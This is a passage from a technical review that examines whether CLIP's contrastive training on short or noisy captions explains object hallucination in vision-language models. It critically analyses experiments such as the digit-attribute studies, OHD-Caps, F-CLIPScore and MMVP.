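| YFCC15M | 36.48% |
| LAION-Aesthetics | 14.34% |
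| LAION-400M | 5.31% |

These figures are rough because a caption that correctly names the kitchen but invents a chair passes the test, while a correct caption fails if the image search misses what it names. LAION-400M probably does well because its makers had already used CLIP to remove poorly matching pairs. OpenAI has kept CLIP's training set private, so outsiders can't calculate its rate.

The closest available figure on caption brevity is how much text CLIP can use. Its text encoder accepts 77 tokens, but the effective length is below 20, according to *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026). Cai and colleagues counted how often LAION-400M captions mention each of 146 concepts. The average colour appears in 2.16% of captions, the average object in 1.63%, and the average photo-editing effect in 0.0118%. Low rates are partly to be expected, because most images don't contain any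 given concept. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't limit their count to images that contain the concept, which would be necessary to measure how one-sided the captions are.

### Changing only how many attributes the captions name

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, trace several of CLIP's peculiarities to information imbalance, meaning that an image holds far more information than its caption. The image encoder processes each image without access to its caption, so the best way to achieve high similarity between the two is to give most weight to what captions usually mention, which tends to be the main object. Schrodi and colleagues call the result object bias.

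Schrodi and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits that they had altered in five ways: thickness (three options), swelling (two), fractures (two), size (two) and colour (seven). A full caption names the digit and all five attributes in random order, such as "5-large-yellow-no swelling-fracture-thinning". It contains about 10.7 bits of information about the image, 3.3 of them for the digit. They then removed attributes from the captions until only the digit and one attribute were left, or about 4.8 bits on average. They kept the images the same and trained separate small CLIP models for each caption setting.

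To measure object bias, they asked how much more similar two image embeddings are if the images share an object, and subtracted the same quantity for attributes:

$$\text{MOAD} = \frac{1}{2|O|}\sum_{o \in O}\left(s_o^{+} - s_o^{-}\right) - \frac{1}{2|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\left(s_a^{+} - s_a^{-}\right)$$

Here $O$ is the set of objects and $A$ is the set of attributes. $s_o^{+}$ is the average cosine similarity between images that both show object $o$, and $s_o^{-}$ is the average similarity between images that show it and images that don't. If sharing a digit raises the similarity from 0.1 to 0.6, and sharing an attribute raises it from 0.2 to 0.3, MOAD is (0.5 − 0.1)/2 = 0.2. Positive values mean a bias towards objects.

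For the modality gap they used two measures. One is the distance between the average image vector and the average text vector. It ignores whether matching pairs are close, and how much of the space the model uses, so they added a relative measure:

$$\text{RMG} = \frac{d_{\text{pair}}}{d_{\text{pair}} + d_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $d_{\text{pair}}$ is the average distance between an image and its own caption, and $d_{\text{within}}$ reflects the average distances among images and among captions.

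As the captions named more attributes, the object bias and the modality gap shrank, and the models recognised digits and attributes more accurately. With full captions, training closed a modality gap that had been large at the start. The image encoders were more biased than the text encoders, as the explanation predicts, because a text encoder has direct access to exactly what is in its caption.

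Even in the sparsest setting, every attribute appeared in some captions, so the models had a weak incentive to record all five. By the argument about sufficient representations, an ideal encoder would have done so. Recognition still suffered, either because the models failed to record some attributes or because they recorded them in a form that was hard to match with words, which Schrodi and colleagues' test required.

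An obvious alternative explanation is that captions simply contain more object words. But in LAION-2B, another set of web captions, attribute words are the more common kind. Schrodi and colleagues argue that the bias comes from how likely a caption is to name a thing given that the image shows it, and they checked this on the digits. Every caption named the digit, while the share naming each attribute varied:

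| Captions naming swelling | Captions naming colour | MOAD with vectors of 12 / 15 / 18 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 0.41 / 0.40 / 0.34 |
| 47% | 80% | 0.34 / 0.25 / 0.31 |
| 73% | 90% | 0.29 / 0.30 / 0.29 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.14 / 0.17 / 0.22 |

The bias towards digits appears in every row, although each digit word is exactly as frequent as each attribute word in the top row and less frequent in the others. Some of the bias remains even when every caption names the digit and all the attributes, so caption content may not be the whole cause. Digits are also more useful for matching images to captions, because they divide the images into ten groups while swelling divides them into two.

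Schrodi and colleagues also trained five models on captions that always mentioned one factor, different for each model, plus another chosen at random. Each model became biased towards its own constant factor, such as colour or thickness. The bias therefore depends on how consistently captions mention a factor, not on whether that factor is an object. An encoder might give a chair in the corner of the kitchen photograph as little weight as an attribute, because captions rarely name such objects. The digit images can't confirm this, since each contains only one object.

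The experiment on real photographs is harder to interpret. Schrodi and colleagues trained three CLIP models on CC12M, a set of 12.4 million web images with the text that websites attach to them, introduced in *Conceptual 12M* (2021). One model received full captions, one a random half of each caption, and one a random quarter, always in consecutive words. The modality gap was smaller with fuller captions. Full captions also gave clearly better retrieval than halves, meaning that the right caption more often ranked first, although the two models ended training with almost the same loss. But cutting a caption in half can remove the main object and break the grammar, so these models show the effect of damaged captions as well as short ones. These results also cover only the gap and retrieval, and the evidence that fuller captions reduce object bias comes from the digit experiment.

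Imperfect matches of other kinds also widen the gap. Schrodi and colleagues trained two identical image encoders to match photographs with photographs. The relative gap ended at 0.006 when both encoders received the same picture, and at 0.149 when one of them received a randomly cropped copy half the time. Imperfect matching may also explain the gap that Mager and colleagues found with differently altered copies of the same digits. Removing badly matched web pairs narrows the gap. Among models trained on CommonPool, a collection for comparing data filters, filtering a mid-sized pool with CLIP lowered the relative gap on COCO from 0.537 to 0.487.

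### Object bias and attribute recognition

Schrodi and colleagues examined 98 contrastive models trained by other groups and found no clear relation between a model's bias towards objects and its accuracy at naming attributes. If this bias made encoders lose attributes, the most biased models should have been the worst at recognising them. Most of the models were biased towards objects, but those trained on larger datasets were less so. Models that were better at recognising objects were usually better at recognising attributes too.

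Attribute accuracy is low. On MIT-States, a set of photographs labeled with 245 kinds of object and 115 adjectives, one standard version of CLIP picked the right object 44.69% of the time and the right adjective 18.65% of the time. But the adjectives may be harder to get right because the test counts only one as correct, even if several fit the picture.

An encoder can have a strong object bias and still identify attributes accurately, partly because MOAD measures how far an attribute moves the vector, and a small but consistent movement may be enough to pick the right word. The 98 models also differ in size, architecture and data, and those differences could hide a harmful effect of the bias. In the digit experiment, where only the captions changed, bias and accuracy moved in opposite directions, but a common cause could explain both changes. Object bias alone is therefore poor evidence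 that an encoder has failed to record attributes. It is an even weaker explanation of object hallucination, unless training affects objects the captions don't name in the same way it affects attributes.

### Captions that omit a detail and captions that get it wrong

Cai and colleagues varied omissions and errors separately. They used MPI3D-Complex, a set of images labelled with seven factors, and wrote captions from the labels. In one series, the captions named only the object's colour at first, then also its shape, size, the camera height and the background colour. In the other, the captions always named all five, but for up to four of them, a random value replaced the true one nine times out of ten. After contrastive training, even a nonlinear classifier did poorly at recovering the omitted factors from the image vectors, and it did equally poorly with the scrambled ones.

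This does not directly contradict Almudévar and colleagues, who found that more than half the information about colour survived when nothing rewarded it, because Cai and colleagues never left out or scrambled colour in this experiment. Almudévar and colleagues also found that little information about shape survived in a closely related dataset. Together, the two results suggest that what an encoder keeps without a reward depends heavily on the kind of detail.

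The experiment provides little evidence about the errors in ordinary web captions. With nine in ten values redrawn at random, a caption giving one of two possible values is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so it is unsurprising that the encoder learned nothing from such captions. By contrast, even in the worst of the web datasets above, the image and caption shared at least one concept in about 64% of pairs.

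In Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-generated scenes, some factors depend on others. When captions named an object's position but not its colour, the colour was partly predictable from the image vectors because position and colour were related in the data. An encoder could represent chairs in the same way, by recording a kitchen table, which makes a chair likely. Predictions from such a vector would usually be correct, but they would be wrong for a kitchen with no chair, where the language model could hallucinate one.

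CLIP is bad at recognising things that captions rarely mention. Cai and colleagues found that CLIP models trained on LAION-400M did better on animals and objects than on emotions and personal traits, although they warn that the groups also differ in visual difficulty. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* reports that, across 34 models, accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of a concept's frequency in the training data, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. The pattern persisted in a model whose training data excluded the 50 million pairs most similar to the test images. Rarity in the training data could explain errors about wormsnakes and tropical kingbirds, which are on the paper's list of rare concepts, but it probably explains few of the errors on POPE, whose questions cover chairs, cars and other everyday objects.

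### Adding an easy clue to good captions

Bleeker and colleagues added information instead of removing it. They took photographs from COCO and Flickr30k, which have careful human captions, and gave each one a number. They put the number across the top of the image in handwritten digits and added the same digits to the end of the caption, leaving the original wording unchanged. They then fine-tuned CLIP on these pairs and trained VSE++, a smaller contrastive model, from scratch.

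The models' score was the sum of six retrieval percentages, with a maximum of 600. When the test pairs also carried numbers, both models scored perfectly. Without the numbers, VSE++ fell to almost zero, and CLIP did worse than it had before any fine-tuning. Adding numbers to only the images or only the captions did not harm CLIP, so the numbers weren't simply covering up something important. The damage also grew when more distinct numbers were used, so that each number identified its pair more precisely.

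Bleeker and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, latent target decoding, comes from *Reducing Predictive Feature Suppression in Resource-Constrained Contrastive Image-Caption Retrieval* (Bleeker, Yates and de Rijke, 2022). It adds a second training task, in which a small network must use the caption's vector to reconstruct a separate language encoder's representation of the same caption. This penalizes the model for keeping only the number. The second, implicit feature modification, changes the contrastive loss by perturbing the features the model currently uses to tell pairs apart, which pushes the model to find others.

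| Score without numbers at test time | Trained without numbers | Trained with numbers | With numbers and target decoding | With numbers and feature modification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Flickr30k | 543.5 | 436.2 | 463.6 | 495.2 |
| CLIP, COCO | 447.5 | 149.4 | 223.4 | 235.5 |
| VSE++, Flickr30k | 409.0 | 3.4 | 274.6 | 3.2 |
| VSE++, COCO | 363.8 | 0.7 | 71.3 | 0.7 |

The first two columns of scores come from the target decoding runs. Feature modification had separate baselines, which differed from these scores by at most ten points. Target decoding recovered about two-thirds of the loss for VSE++ on Flickr30k, but a fifth to a quarter in the other cases. Feature modification recovered about half of CLIP's loss on Flickr30k and a quarter on COCO, but none of the loss for VSE++.

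These captions were still accurate and no shorter than before, yet the encoders stopped using most of the information in them. Good captions therefore don't ensure that an encoder learns their content if an easier cue also identifies the matching image and caption. Real captions rarely contain a cue as easy as a unique code, although a product name printed on the packet and repeated in the caption might come close. The experiment shows what contrastive training can do under extreme conditions, but not how much information CLIP lost in its original training. It also tests only the image embedding, not the patch tokens.

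### Rewriting and lengthening captions

Since 2025 several groups have replaced web captions with longer ones written by multimodal language models. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this for 147 million image-text pairs in *HQ-CLIP*. They had GPT-4o write 10,000 examples, fine-tuned a smaller model on them, and used that model to produce four texts for each image: a detailed description, a subtly wrong version of it, a few short tags, and some wrong tags. The CLIP trained on these texts averaged 58.6% accuracy over 38 tests, compared with 55.9% for a standard CLIP trained on the same collection with its original captions. Its COCO retrieval score was 52.2, compared with 43.7 for the standard CLIP.

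Better descriptions account for only part of that gain, because Wei and colleagues also added loss terms for the tags and the wrong descriptions. The wrong descriptions needed a separate term because adding them to the batch as hard negatives had worked poorly. Training on generated captions alone was also worse than mixing them with the originals, which Wei and colleagues attributed to the similarity among generated captions. One model describing 147 million images may well write long but one-sided captions. It can also hallucinate and replace a brief caption with a wrong one. Schrodi and colleagues avoided this risk by shortening human captions instead of enriching them.

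Longer captions can also make the matching task too easy, as the numbers did. *TIPSv2* (2026) describes captions that leave out a panda's dangling legs or the fact that a picture is a cartoon, and replaces them with detailed ones from Google's Gemini. In preliminary experiments, the detailed captions did worse on their own, and alternating at random between detailed and simple captions worked better. The paper suggests that so much detail lets the model tell the pairs in a batch apart without learning robust features.

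Whether longer captions appear to help also depends on the test. *LAION-BVD* (2026) reports that captions of about seven words on the main object gave slightly better classification than less restricted ones. In *TextTeacher* (2026), which uses captions to help train an image classifier, caption length had no clear relation to accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of naming the main object, although the shortest captions did best and the longest worst. Naming the main object doesn't test what an encoder has lost about the rest of the picture, so these results don't count against the idea that training on short captions makes encoders lose detail.

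Few of these experiments isolate the effect of the captions on the encoder. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* criticises earlier work on long captions for changing the architecture along with the captions. It freezes the vision encoder and varies only the text. This isolates the effect of the text on matching, but better captions can't improve the visual information a frozen encoder extracts.

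Two of the rewriting projects put their encoders into LLaVA-1.5. Wei and colleagues report that theirs performed better overall than other encoders of the same type with similar amounts of training. *VITRIX-CLIPIN* (2025) trained an encoder on long captions and included the hallucination benchmark POPE among its tests of the resulting model. It highlights gains on MMVP, a set of questions about image pairs that CLIP has trouble telling apart, and on the general benchmarks MME and MMBench, but not on POPE. LLaVA-1.5 already does well on POPE with the original CLIP encoder, so it had less room to improve there than on MMVP, where it scores 24.7. The new encoder was also trained on image-editing data, so even a large drop in hallucination would not have shown that the captions were responsible.

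### Noisy captions in the connector's training

LLaVA's own training also uses captions, in a first stage that trains only the connector. Oh and Hwang (2025), in *Vision-Encoders (Already) Know What They See*, tested whether filtering these captions reduces hallucination. They built a LLaVA-style model from CLIP and Llama 2 and ranked its training captions by F-CLIPScore, the average of CLIP's similarity scores for the whole caption and for each noun in it. When they dropped the lowest-scoring 30%, accuracy on POPE rose from 50.58% to 55.5%. They conclude that better data can reduce object hallucination without any change to the encoder or the language model.

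The other results make this hard to accept. Oh and Hwang tried three ways of scoring captions, each with five cut-offs:

| Share of captions removed | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-CLIPScore | 51.6 | 55.5 | 50.6 | 50.1 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary CLIP score | 52.2 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 53.1 | 50.0 |
| Score from CLIP fine-tuned on OHD-Caps | 49.8 | 49.8 | 50.8 | 49.8 | 52.6 |

The 55.5% is the best of fifteen results, which average 51.0%, barely above guessing. With F-CLIPScore, the gain almost disappears if the filter removes 40% of the captions instead of 30%. If removing bad captions caused the gain, accuracy should change more smoothly with the cut-off.

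POPE could also measure little at this stage because the models had not yet gone through instruction tuning, the second stage of LLaVA-1.5's training, which includes short yes/no questions. Oh and Hwang say they lacked the computing power for it. A model that tends to answer yes, like the original LLaVA, would have accuracy near 50%, and a slight change in how often it answers yes could move that accuracy by a few points. If the improvement persisted after instruction tuning, it would suggest that the captions used to train the connector were responsible, because every run used the same CLIP encoder.

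## Tests that ask CLIP to match images and captions

To find out what contrastive training did to CLIP, researchers have tested it on the kind of task it was trained on. They give it an image and several captions and check which caption gets the highest similarity. When CLIP chooses wrongly, the image embedding may lack the detail that separates the captions, or the text embedding may hardly change when one word of a caption changes. The scoring rule may also be at fault, because it reduces the whole comparison to a single cosine. Only a fault in the image encoder would carry over to LLaVA-1.5, which uses neither CLIP's text encoder nor its similarity score.

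### Twenty-seven false captions for each image

Liu and colleagues built OHD-Caps to look for object hallucination in CLIP alone, without a language model. They cited an earlier finding that CLIP encoders identified simple spatial relations correctly only 55.0% of the time, compared with 98.8% for people, and suspected a similar weakness with objects.

The test set has 500 images each from COCO, Flickr30k and NoCaps. The NoCaps images show kinds of object that COCO doesn't cover. Each image has one correct caption, which GPT-4 rewrites into 27 false ones. In 21 of these, GPT-4 adds objects that are not in the picture. Liu and colleagues use a segmentation program to list the objects in the picture, then choose nine that are not on the list, three for each of POPE's settings (random, popular and adversarial). GPT-4 inserts each object in a group of three on its own, each pair, and all three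 together, which makes seven captions per group. For the other six captions, GPT-4 takes three objects that are in the picture and removes one or two of them from the caption. If the caption never mentioned the object, GPT-4 changes another object, a colour or some other property instead.

CLIP gets an image right only if it gives the correct caption a higher similarity score than all 27 others, so random guessing would be right 1 time in 28, or 3.6%.

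| Correct caption ranked first (%) | COCO | Flickr30k | NoCaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 22.4 | 22.6 | 12.0 | 19.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 26.0 | 27.0 | 16.8 | 23.3 |
| CECLIP | 52.8 | 40.8 | 23.4 | 39.0 |
| SigLIP, largest version | 50.8 | 41.4 | 26.6 | 39.6 |
| BLIP2 | 62.6 | 42.2 | 41.2 | 48.7 |

LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version of CLIP as its encoder. CECLIP is a CLIP model fine-tuned on COCO with subtly wrong captions, and SigLIP uses a contrastive loss that judges each image-caption pair separately. Liu and colleagues conclude that CLIP is prone to object hallucination even on its own, so the way a multimodal language model combines vision and language can't be the only cause.

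The scores are low partly because CLIP must rank the correct caption above all 27 false ones to get an image right. If it beat each false caption 94% of the time, and the comparisons were independent, it would get only 19% of images right. The comparisons are not independent, since each inserted object appears in four of the seven captions in its group, so the true rate per caption is probably somewhat lower than 94%. Still, a score of 19% does not mean that CLIP is wrong about four objects out of five. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, which used only one false sentence per image, CLIP chose correctly about five times in six.

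Some of the captions that OHD-Caps labels false are true. In one example, the correct caption describes a person on a snowboard weaving down a mountain slope, and the version with the person removed describes only a snowboard gliding down the slope. That caption is incomplete, but nothing in it is made up. In another, GPT-4 added "under the sky" to a caption about a barber working by the side of a street, which is presumably true because the street is outdoors. If CLIP chooses either caption over the correct one, OHD-Caps counts it as a hallucination. Such cases probably don't explain most of the errors, because Oh and Hwang found that CLIP tended to pick captions with extra objects.

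Comparing the models gives some hints about the source of these errors. BLIP2 did best, and it too uses a frozen CLIP-type encoder. Unlike CLIP, it scores a caption with a further network that processes the image features and the words together and judges whether they match. Its training also differs from CLIP's, so the better score can't be attributed to the scoring method alone. Two other models scored lower after training on more images. BLIP, an earlier model from the same series as BLIP2, fell from 47.1% with 14 million images to 36.7% with 129 million, and XVLM fell from 38.7% with 4 million to 27.7% with 16 million. This fits the complaint about noisy web captions if the larger collections contain a larger share of them, though Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

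### What CLIP learns from the false captions

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned CLIP on 16,000 other images, using the 27 false captions of each one as additional wrong answers in the contrastive loss. The 336-pixel version rose from 23.3% to 88.8%. A smaller version, ViT-B/32, rose from 14.3% to 80.1%, then to 82.5% with two extra loss terms that enforce a margin between better and worse captions. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from adding hard negatives, captions that are nearly correct, to the same type of loss CLIP was originally trained with. This is good evidence for the argument that easy negatives teach little.

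It is less clear what ViT-L/14 learned when fine-tuning on just 160 images improved it from about 20% to 60%. So few images can hardly teach an encoder to detect everyday objects it couldn't detect before. It seems more likely that the model learned to make better use of information already in the image embedding, or learned something about the captions.

The captions offer a shortcut, because people wrote the correct ones and GPT-4 wrote all the false ones, often by adding an unrelated object to a sentence that was complete without it. A model could raise its score by learning to recognise the wording of the false captions and moving their vectors away from images in general, whatever the images show. Liu and colleagues report no control for this, such as a test of how well a model can pick the human caption without the image. The shortcut would have worked just as well on NoCaps, where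 GPT-4 also wrote the false captions. They emphasise that the fine-tuned ViT-B/32 got 82.0% there, with objects that were not in its training data.

Oh and Hwang repeated the fine-tuning and compared CLIP's embeddings before and after it. The image embeddings changed about as much for images on which the original CLIP had chosen correctly as for those on which it had failed. If fine-tuning had fixed particular blind spots, we might expect a larger change where CLIP had failed. The text embeddings of false captions changed differently from those of correct captions. The text encoder never receives the image, so this must come from some difference in wording between the two groups.

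One of Oh and Hwang's examples fits this too. The picture shows a woman and two children in the street with a tennis racquet. The original CLIP chose a caption that mentioned the racquet but added a car and a chair. The fine-tuned CLIP chose one about a woman and two dogs in a park with a frisbee. A model that had learned to check each object against the picture should have rejected the dogs easily, but that caption reads smoothly, with no objects awkwardly added. Oh and Hwang describe this as a tendency and don't report how often it happens, and the fine-tuned model still chose correctly for most images. It also classified photographs about as well as before, with an average accuracy of 66.0% for ViT-B/32 compared with 65.6%, so it had not stopped using the image.

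Liu and colleagues also put the fine-tuned image encoder into LLaVA-1.5. This is a better test of the image encoder because LLaVA-1.5 does not use CLIP's text encoder.

### A different score for the same image embeddings

Oh and Hwang left CLIP as it was and changed only how they scored a caption. They used F-CLIPScore, the same average of sentence and noun similarities with which they filtered the connector's training captions. For a caption $s$ with nouns $n_1, \dots, n_N$, and with $\text{sim}$ for CLIP's similarity to the image,

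$$\text{F-CLIPScore}(s) = \frac{\text{sim}(s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{sim}(n_i)}{N+1}$$

Suppose the photograph of the kitchen table with the bowl has a similarity of 0.30 to "a bowl on a table" and 0.31 to "a bowl on a table beside a chair". The ordinary score is then higher for the caption with the invented chair. Suppose also that the single words score 0.24 for "bowl", 0.23 for "table" and 0.17 for "chair". The correct caption now has the higher average, at (0.30 + 0.24 + 0.23)/3, or 0.257, compared with (0.31 + 0.24 + 0.23 + 0.17)/4, or 0.238, for the other.

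On OHD-Caps the new score nearly tripled CLIP's accuracy on COCO and Flickr30k, and did better than that on NoCaps:

| Correct caption ranked first (%) | COCO | Flickr30k | NoCaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L, ordinary score | 22.6 | 22.6 | 12.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L, F-CLIPScore | 62.2 | 62.2 | 46.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L fine-tuned on OHD-Caps, ordinary score | 84.0 | 89.2 | 85.2 |

The first two rows use the same image embeddings but compare them with different text. For about 40% of the COCO images, then, CLIP failed under the ordinary score even though the image embedding contained usable information. In the ordinary test, one text vector has to represent a whole sentence, and adding "beside a chair" may barely change it. The mismatch is easier to detect when "chair" has its own vector. This agrees with the geometric analysis by Kang and colleagues, in which cosine similarity can capture which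 objects are in a picture but has trouble with how they combine. If the text encoder and the scoring rule cause most of the errors on OHD-Caps, we can infer little about LLaVA-1.5 from those errors, because it uses neither.

Averaging tends to make F-CLIPScore favour captions with fewer nouns. In the example, the whole sentence matches the picture better than any single noun does. Each added noun reduces the sentence's share of the average, which can lower the score even when the object is in the picture. Suppose a spoon lies beside the bowl, the word "spoon" scores 0.235, the same as the average of the other two nouns, and the sentence that includes it scores 0.31. The average is still only 0.254, below the 0.257 of the caption that leaves the spoon out. This tendency should help F-CLIPScore on OHD-Caps, where 21 of the 27 false captions are false because GPT-4 added nouns.

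Some of the gain may therefore have nothing to do with the picture. A preference for fewer nouns can't explain all of it, because that preference would favour the captions from which GPT-4 had removed an object. But the original CLIP's errors were mostly towards added objects, so a penalty on nouns would correct its most common mistake while the ordinary similarity dealt with the rest. The size of this effect could be measured by adding objects that really are in the picture and checking whether the score falls less than it does for absent ones. Whichever explanation is right, the result weakens the case that OHD-Caps reveals a defect in CLIP's vision, because either the image embedding contained the information needed to detect absent objects, or a simple correction for caption length substantially improves scores on a test meant to measure vision.

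With F-CLIPScore, CLIP still scores 21.8 percentage points below the fine-tuned model on COCO, 27.0 below on Flickr30k and 38.6 below on NoCaps. These experiments don't show which part of CLIP is responsible for the gap, because fine-tuning changed the image and text encoders together and may have taught the model to spot GPT-4's rewrites. Fine-tuning the text encoder with the image encoder frozen would help identify the cause. If accuracy still rose to 85%, the original image embeddings were adequate for the test, provided the gain didn't come from shortcuts such as spotting the rewrites.

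Oh and Hwang made a stronger claim in their first draft than in the version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026. They claimed in the draft's title that vision encoders already know what they see, and in its abstract they called the encoder's capacity "already enough" for detecting object hallucination. The published version, *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, concludes only that this capacity is "not necessarily a major limiting factor". It also states that the study mainly concerns choosing among given captions, as in OHD-Caps, rather than writing captions freely. The narrower claim fits the evidence better. Under F-CLIPScore, CLIP was still wrong about more than a third of the COCO images and more than half of the NoCaps images, and picking the best of 28 captions is quite different from deciding whether to mention an object when writing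 a caption.

### Pairs of images that CLIP hardly tells apart

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, started from images instead of captions, so their first step didn't use CLIP's text encoder. They searched two large image collections, ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, for pairs of images that look different but have nearly identical CLIP embeddings. To find visible differences automatically, they used DINOv2, a vision encoder trained on images without text. They called a pair CLIP-blind if its cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2.

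They then inspected the pairs by eye and wrote simple two-option questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right, or whether a butterfly's wings are closer to open or closed. The benchmark, MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns), has 150 pairs and 300 questions. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing would score about 25%.

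Four volunteers answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. If that figure counts single questions, they got both questions right in roughly 92% of pairs. GPT-4V, then OpenAI's best model, got 38.7% of pairs right in late 2023. Gemini also scored above 25%, while LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and Google's Bard scored below it.

When the correct answer differs between the two images of a pair, as it usually does, a model that can't tell them apart and always gives its preferred answer gets the pair wrong. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24.7%, which is below the level of guessing but better than such a model would do. To get a pair right, it has to respond differently to two images whose CLIP embeddings are nearly the same. Some of its correct pairs may be luck, if a slight difference in the embeddings tipped an uncertain answer the right way.

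The original LLaVA, with images at the same resolution, scored 6.0%. Both models use a frozen CLIP encoder, so the fourfold improvement came from the language model, the connector or the training data. Some of it may have come from LLaVA-1.5 losing the original's tendency to agree.

Two images can also meet the definition of a CLIP-blind pair even if their embeddings record the detail that differs between them. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still about 18 degrees apart, and a text vector could be up to 0.32 more similar to one than to the other. In the example of the red car and the black ball, a gap of 0.02 was enough to favour the right caption clearly. High similarity therefore shows that CLIP gives the difference little weight, which its training would encourage if captions seldom mention which way a dog is facing, but the embedding may still contain the difference.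 High similarity between embeddings is even weaker evidence that the patch tokens have lost it.

Tong and colleagues tested whether the language model caused the errors. GPT-4V scored 40.3% when they swapped the order of the two options and 37.3% when they labelled the options with numbers instead of letters. They take the similar scores as a sign that the fault lies in vision rather than the language model. The scores do make it unlikely that GPT-4V was favouring the first option or the letter (a). But a language model biased towards describing butterflies with open wings will answer "open" whatever the order or labels, so these tests can't rule out that kind of bias.

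### Nine visual patterns

Tong and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4 to find out what the pairs had in common, and it listed nine general patterns. They then turned some of the questions into short descriptions and added a few more to make a second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, with 15 pairs of images and texts per pattern. It tests whether CLIP-type models can match both images of a pair with their texts.

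| Pairs matched correctly (%) | CLIP, 224 pixels | CLIP, 336 pixels | SigLIP | DFN | EVA02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | 13.3 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 |
| Presence of specific features | 13.3 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 20.0 |
| State and condition | 20.0 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 73.3 | 66.7 |
| Quantity and count | 20.0 | 20.0 | 40.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Position and relation | 13.3 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
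| Colour and appearance | 53.3 | 20.0 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | 20.0 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| Text | 6.7 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 13.3 | 33.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 33.3 |
| Average | 19.3 | 20.0 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 33.3 |

SigLIP and DFN have about twice as many parameters as CLIP, and EVA02 has nearly twelve times as many. Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more data help with only two patterns, colour and state, and that scaling alone won't fix the rest. Size isn't decisive, since EVA02 did worse on average than two models a fifth as large. But the newer models roughly doubled CLIP's average, and SigLIP and DFN also did much better on viewpoint. The comparison favours the newer models, because Tong and colleagues used OpenAI's CLIP to find the blind pairs and so selected images on which that model was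 weak.

The scores for single patterns are too noisy to support fine distinctions. Each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes the score by 6.67 percentage points. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) warns that the values "should not be interpreted individually". For example, the 224-pixel and 336-pixel versions of CLIP have nearly the same average score, but at the higher resolution the score for colour falls from 53.3% to 20.0% and the score for state rises from 20.0% to 40.0%. There is no obvious reason why higher resolution would make colours so much harder to recognise.

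A stricter way of scoring the same kind of pairs requires the model to choose the right text for each image and the right image for each text. Random guessing would succeed on one pair in six. In *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), CLIP succeeded on 5.2% of the pairs, and no model did better than 6%. CECLIP, which had done much better than ordinary CLIP on OHD-Caps, scored 1.5%. There were only 135 pairs, of which CLIP got seven right and CECLIP two, so CECLIP may not really be worse. But training against subtly wrong captions evidently did not help it with subtly different images, which adds to the suspicion that part of the improvement from such training is in handling text.

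Only one of the nine patterns, the presence of specific features, is close to object hallucination. The others concern attributes, relations, counts and reading text. Even if MMVP showed that CLIP causes a model to misjudge which way a dog is facing, that would not necessarily explain why a model reports a chair in a kitchen that has none.

### Whether CLIP's weaknesses carry over

The most direct argument in *Eyes Wide Shut?* for blaming CLIP is a correlation between its scores and those of multimodal language models. Tong and colleagues sorted the MMVP questions into the nine patterns and compared each model's score on each pattern with CLIP's score on MMVP-VLM. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP-type encoders. Tong and colleagues interpret this as a sign that CLIP's weaknesses carry over to the models built on it.

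These correlations are imprecise because each rests on only nine data points. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from 0.49 to 0.97 for LLaVA-1.5 and from 0.09 to 0.93 for InstructBLIP. These ranges also ignore the uncertainty in each point. If CLIP's true accuracy on a pattern is 20%, its measured score on 15 pairs will typically be off by about 10 points. Scores from the two versions of CLIP in the table have a correlation of only 0.21 across the nine patterns, so LLaVA-1.5's correlation of 0.87 with "CLIP" may depend a good deal on which version supplied the scores. LLaVA-1.5 uses the 336-pixel version. In the 224-pixel version, colour alone accounts for about four-fifths of the variation in scores, so a high correlation with that version would show little more than that LLaVA-1.5 is also good at colours.

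MMVP contains only pairs that CLIP embeds almost identically, with no comparison set of equally subtle pairs that CLIP separates well. The low scores could therefore just mean that the questions are hard for this generation of models. If LLaVA-1.5 did well on such comparison pairs and badly on the MMVP pairs, CLIP's embedding would be a plausible cause. Pairs that DINOv2 confuses and CLIP separates would also be a useful control, because a model that uses CLIP should find them easier.

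Even a reliable correlation would not show that LLaVA-1.5 inherits its weaknesses from CLIP. Some patterns may be harder for any system that learns from pictures and text, since people often mention colours but rarely mention which way a dog is facing. That gap would affect CLIP's training data, the captions that train the connector, and the questions that train the language model to answer, so LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP could develop the same weaknesses separately.

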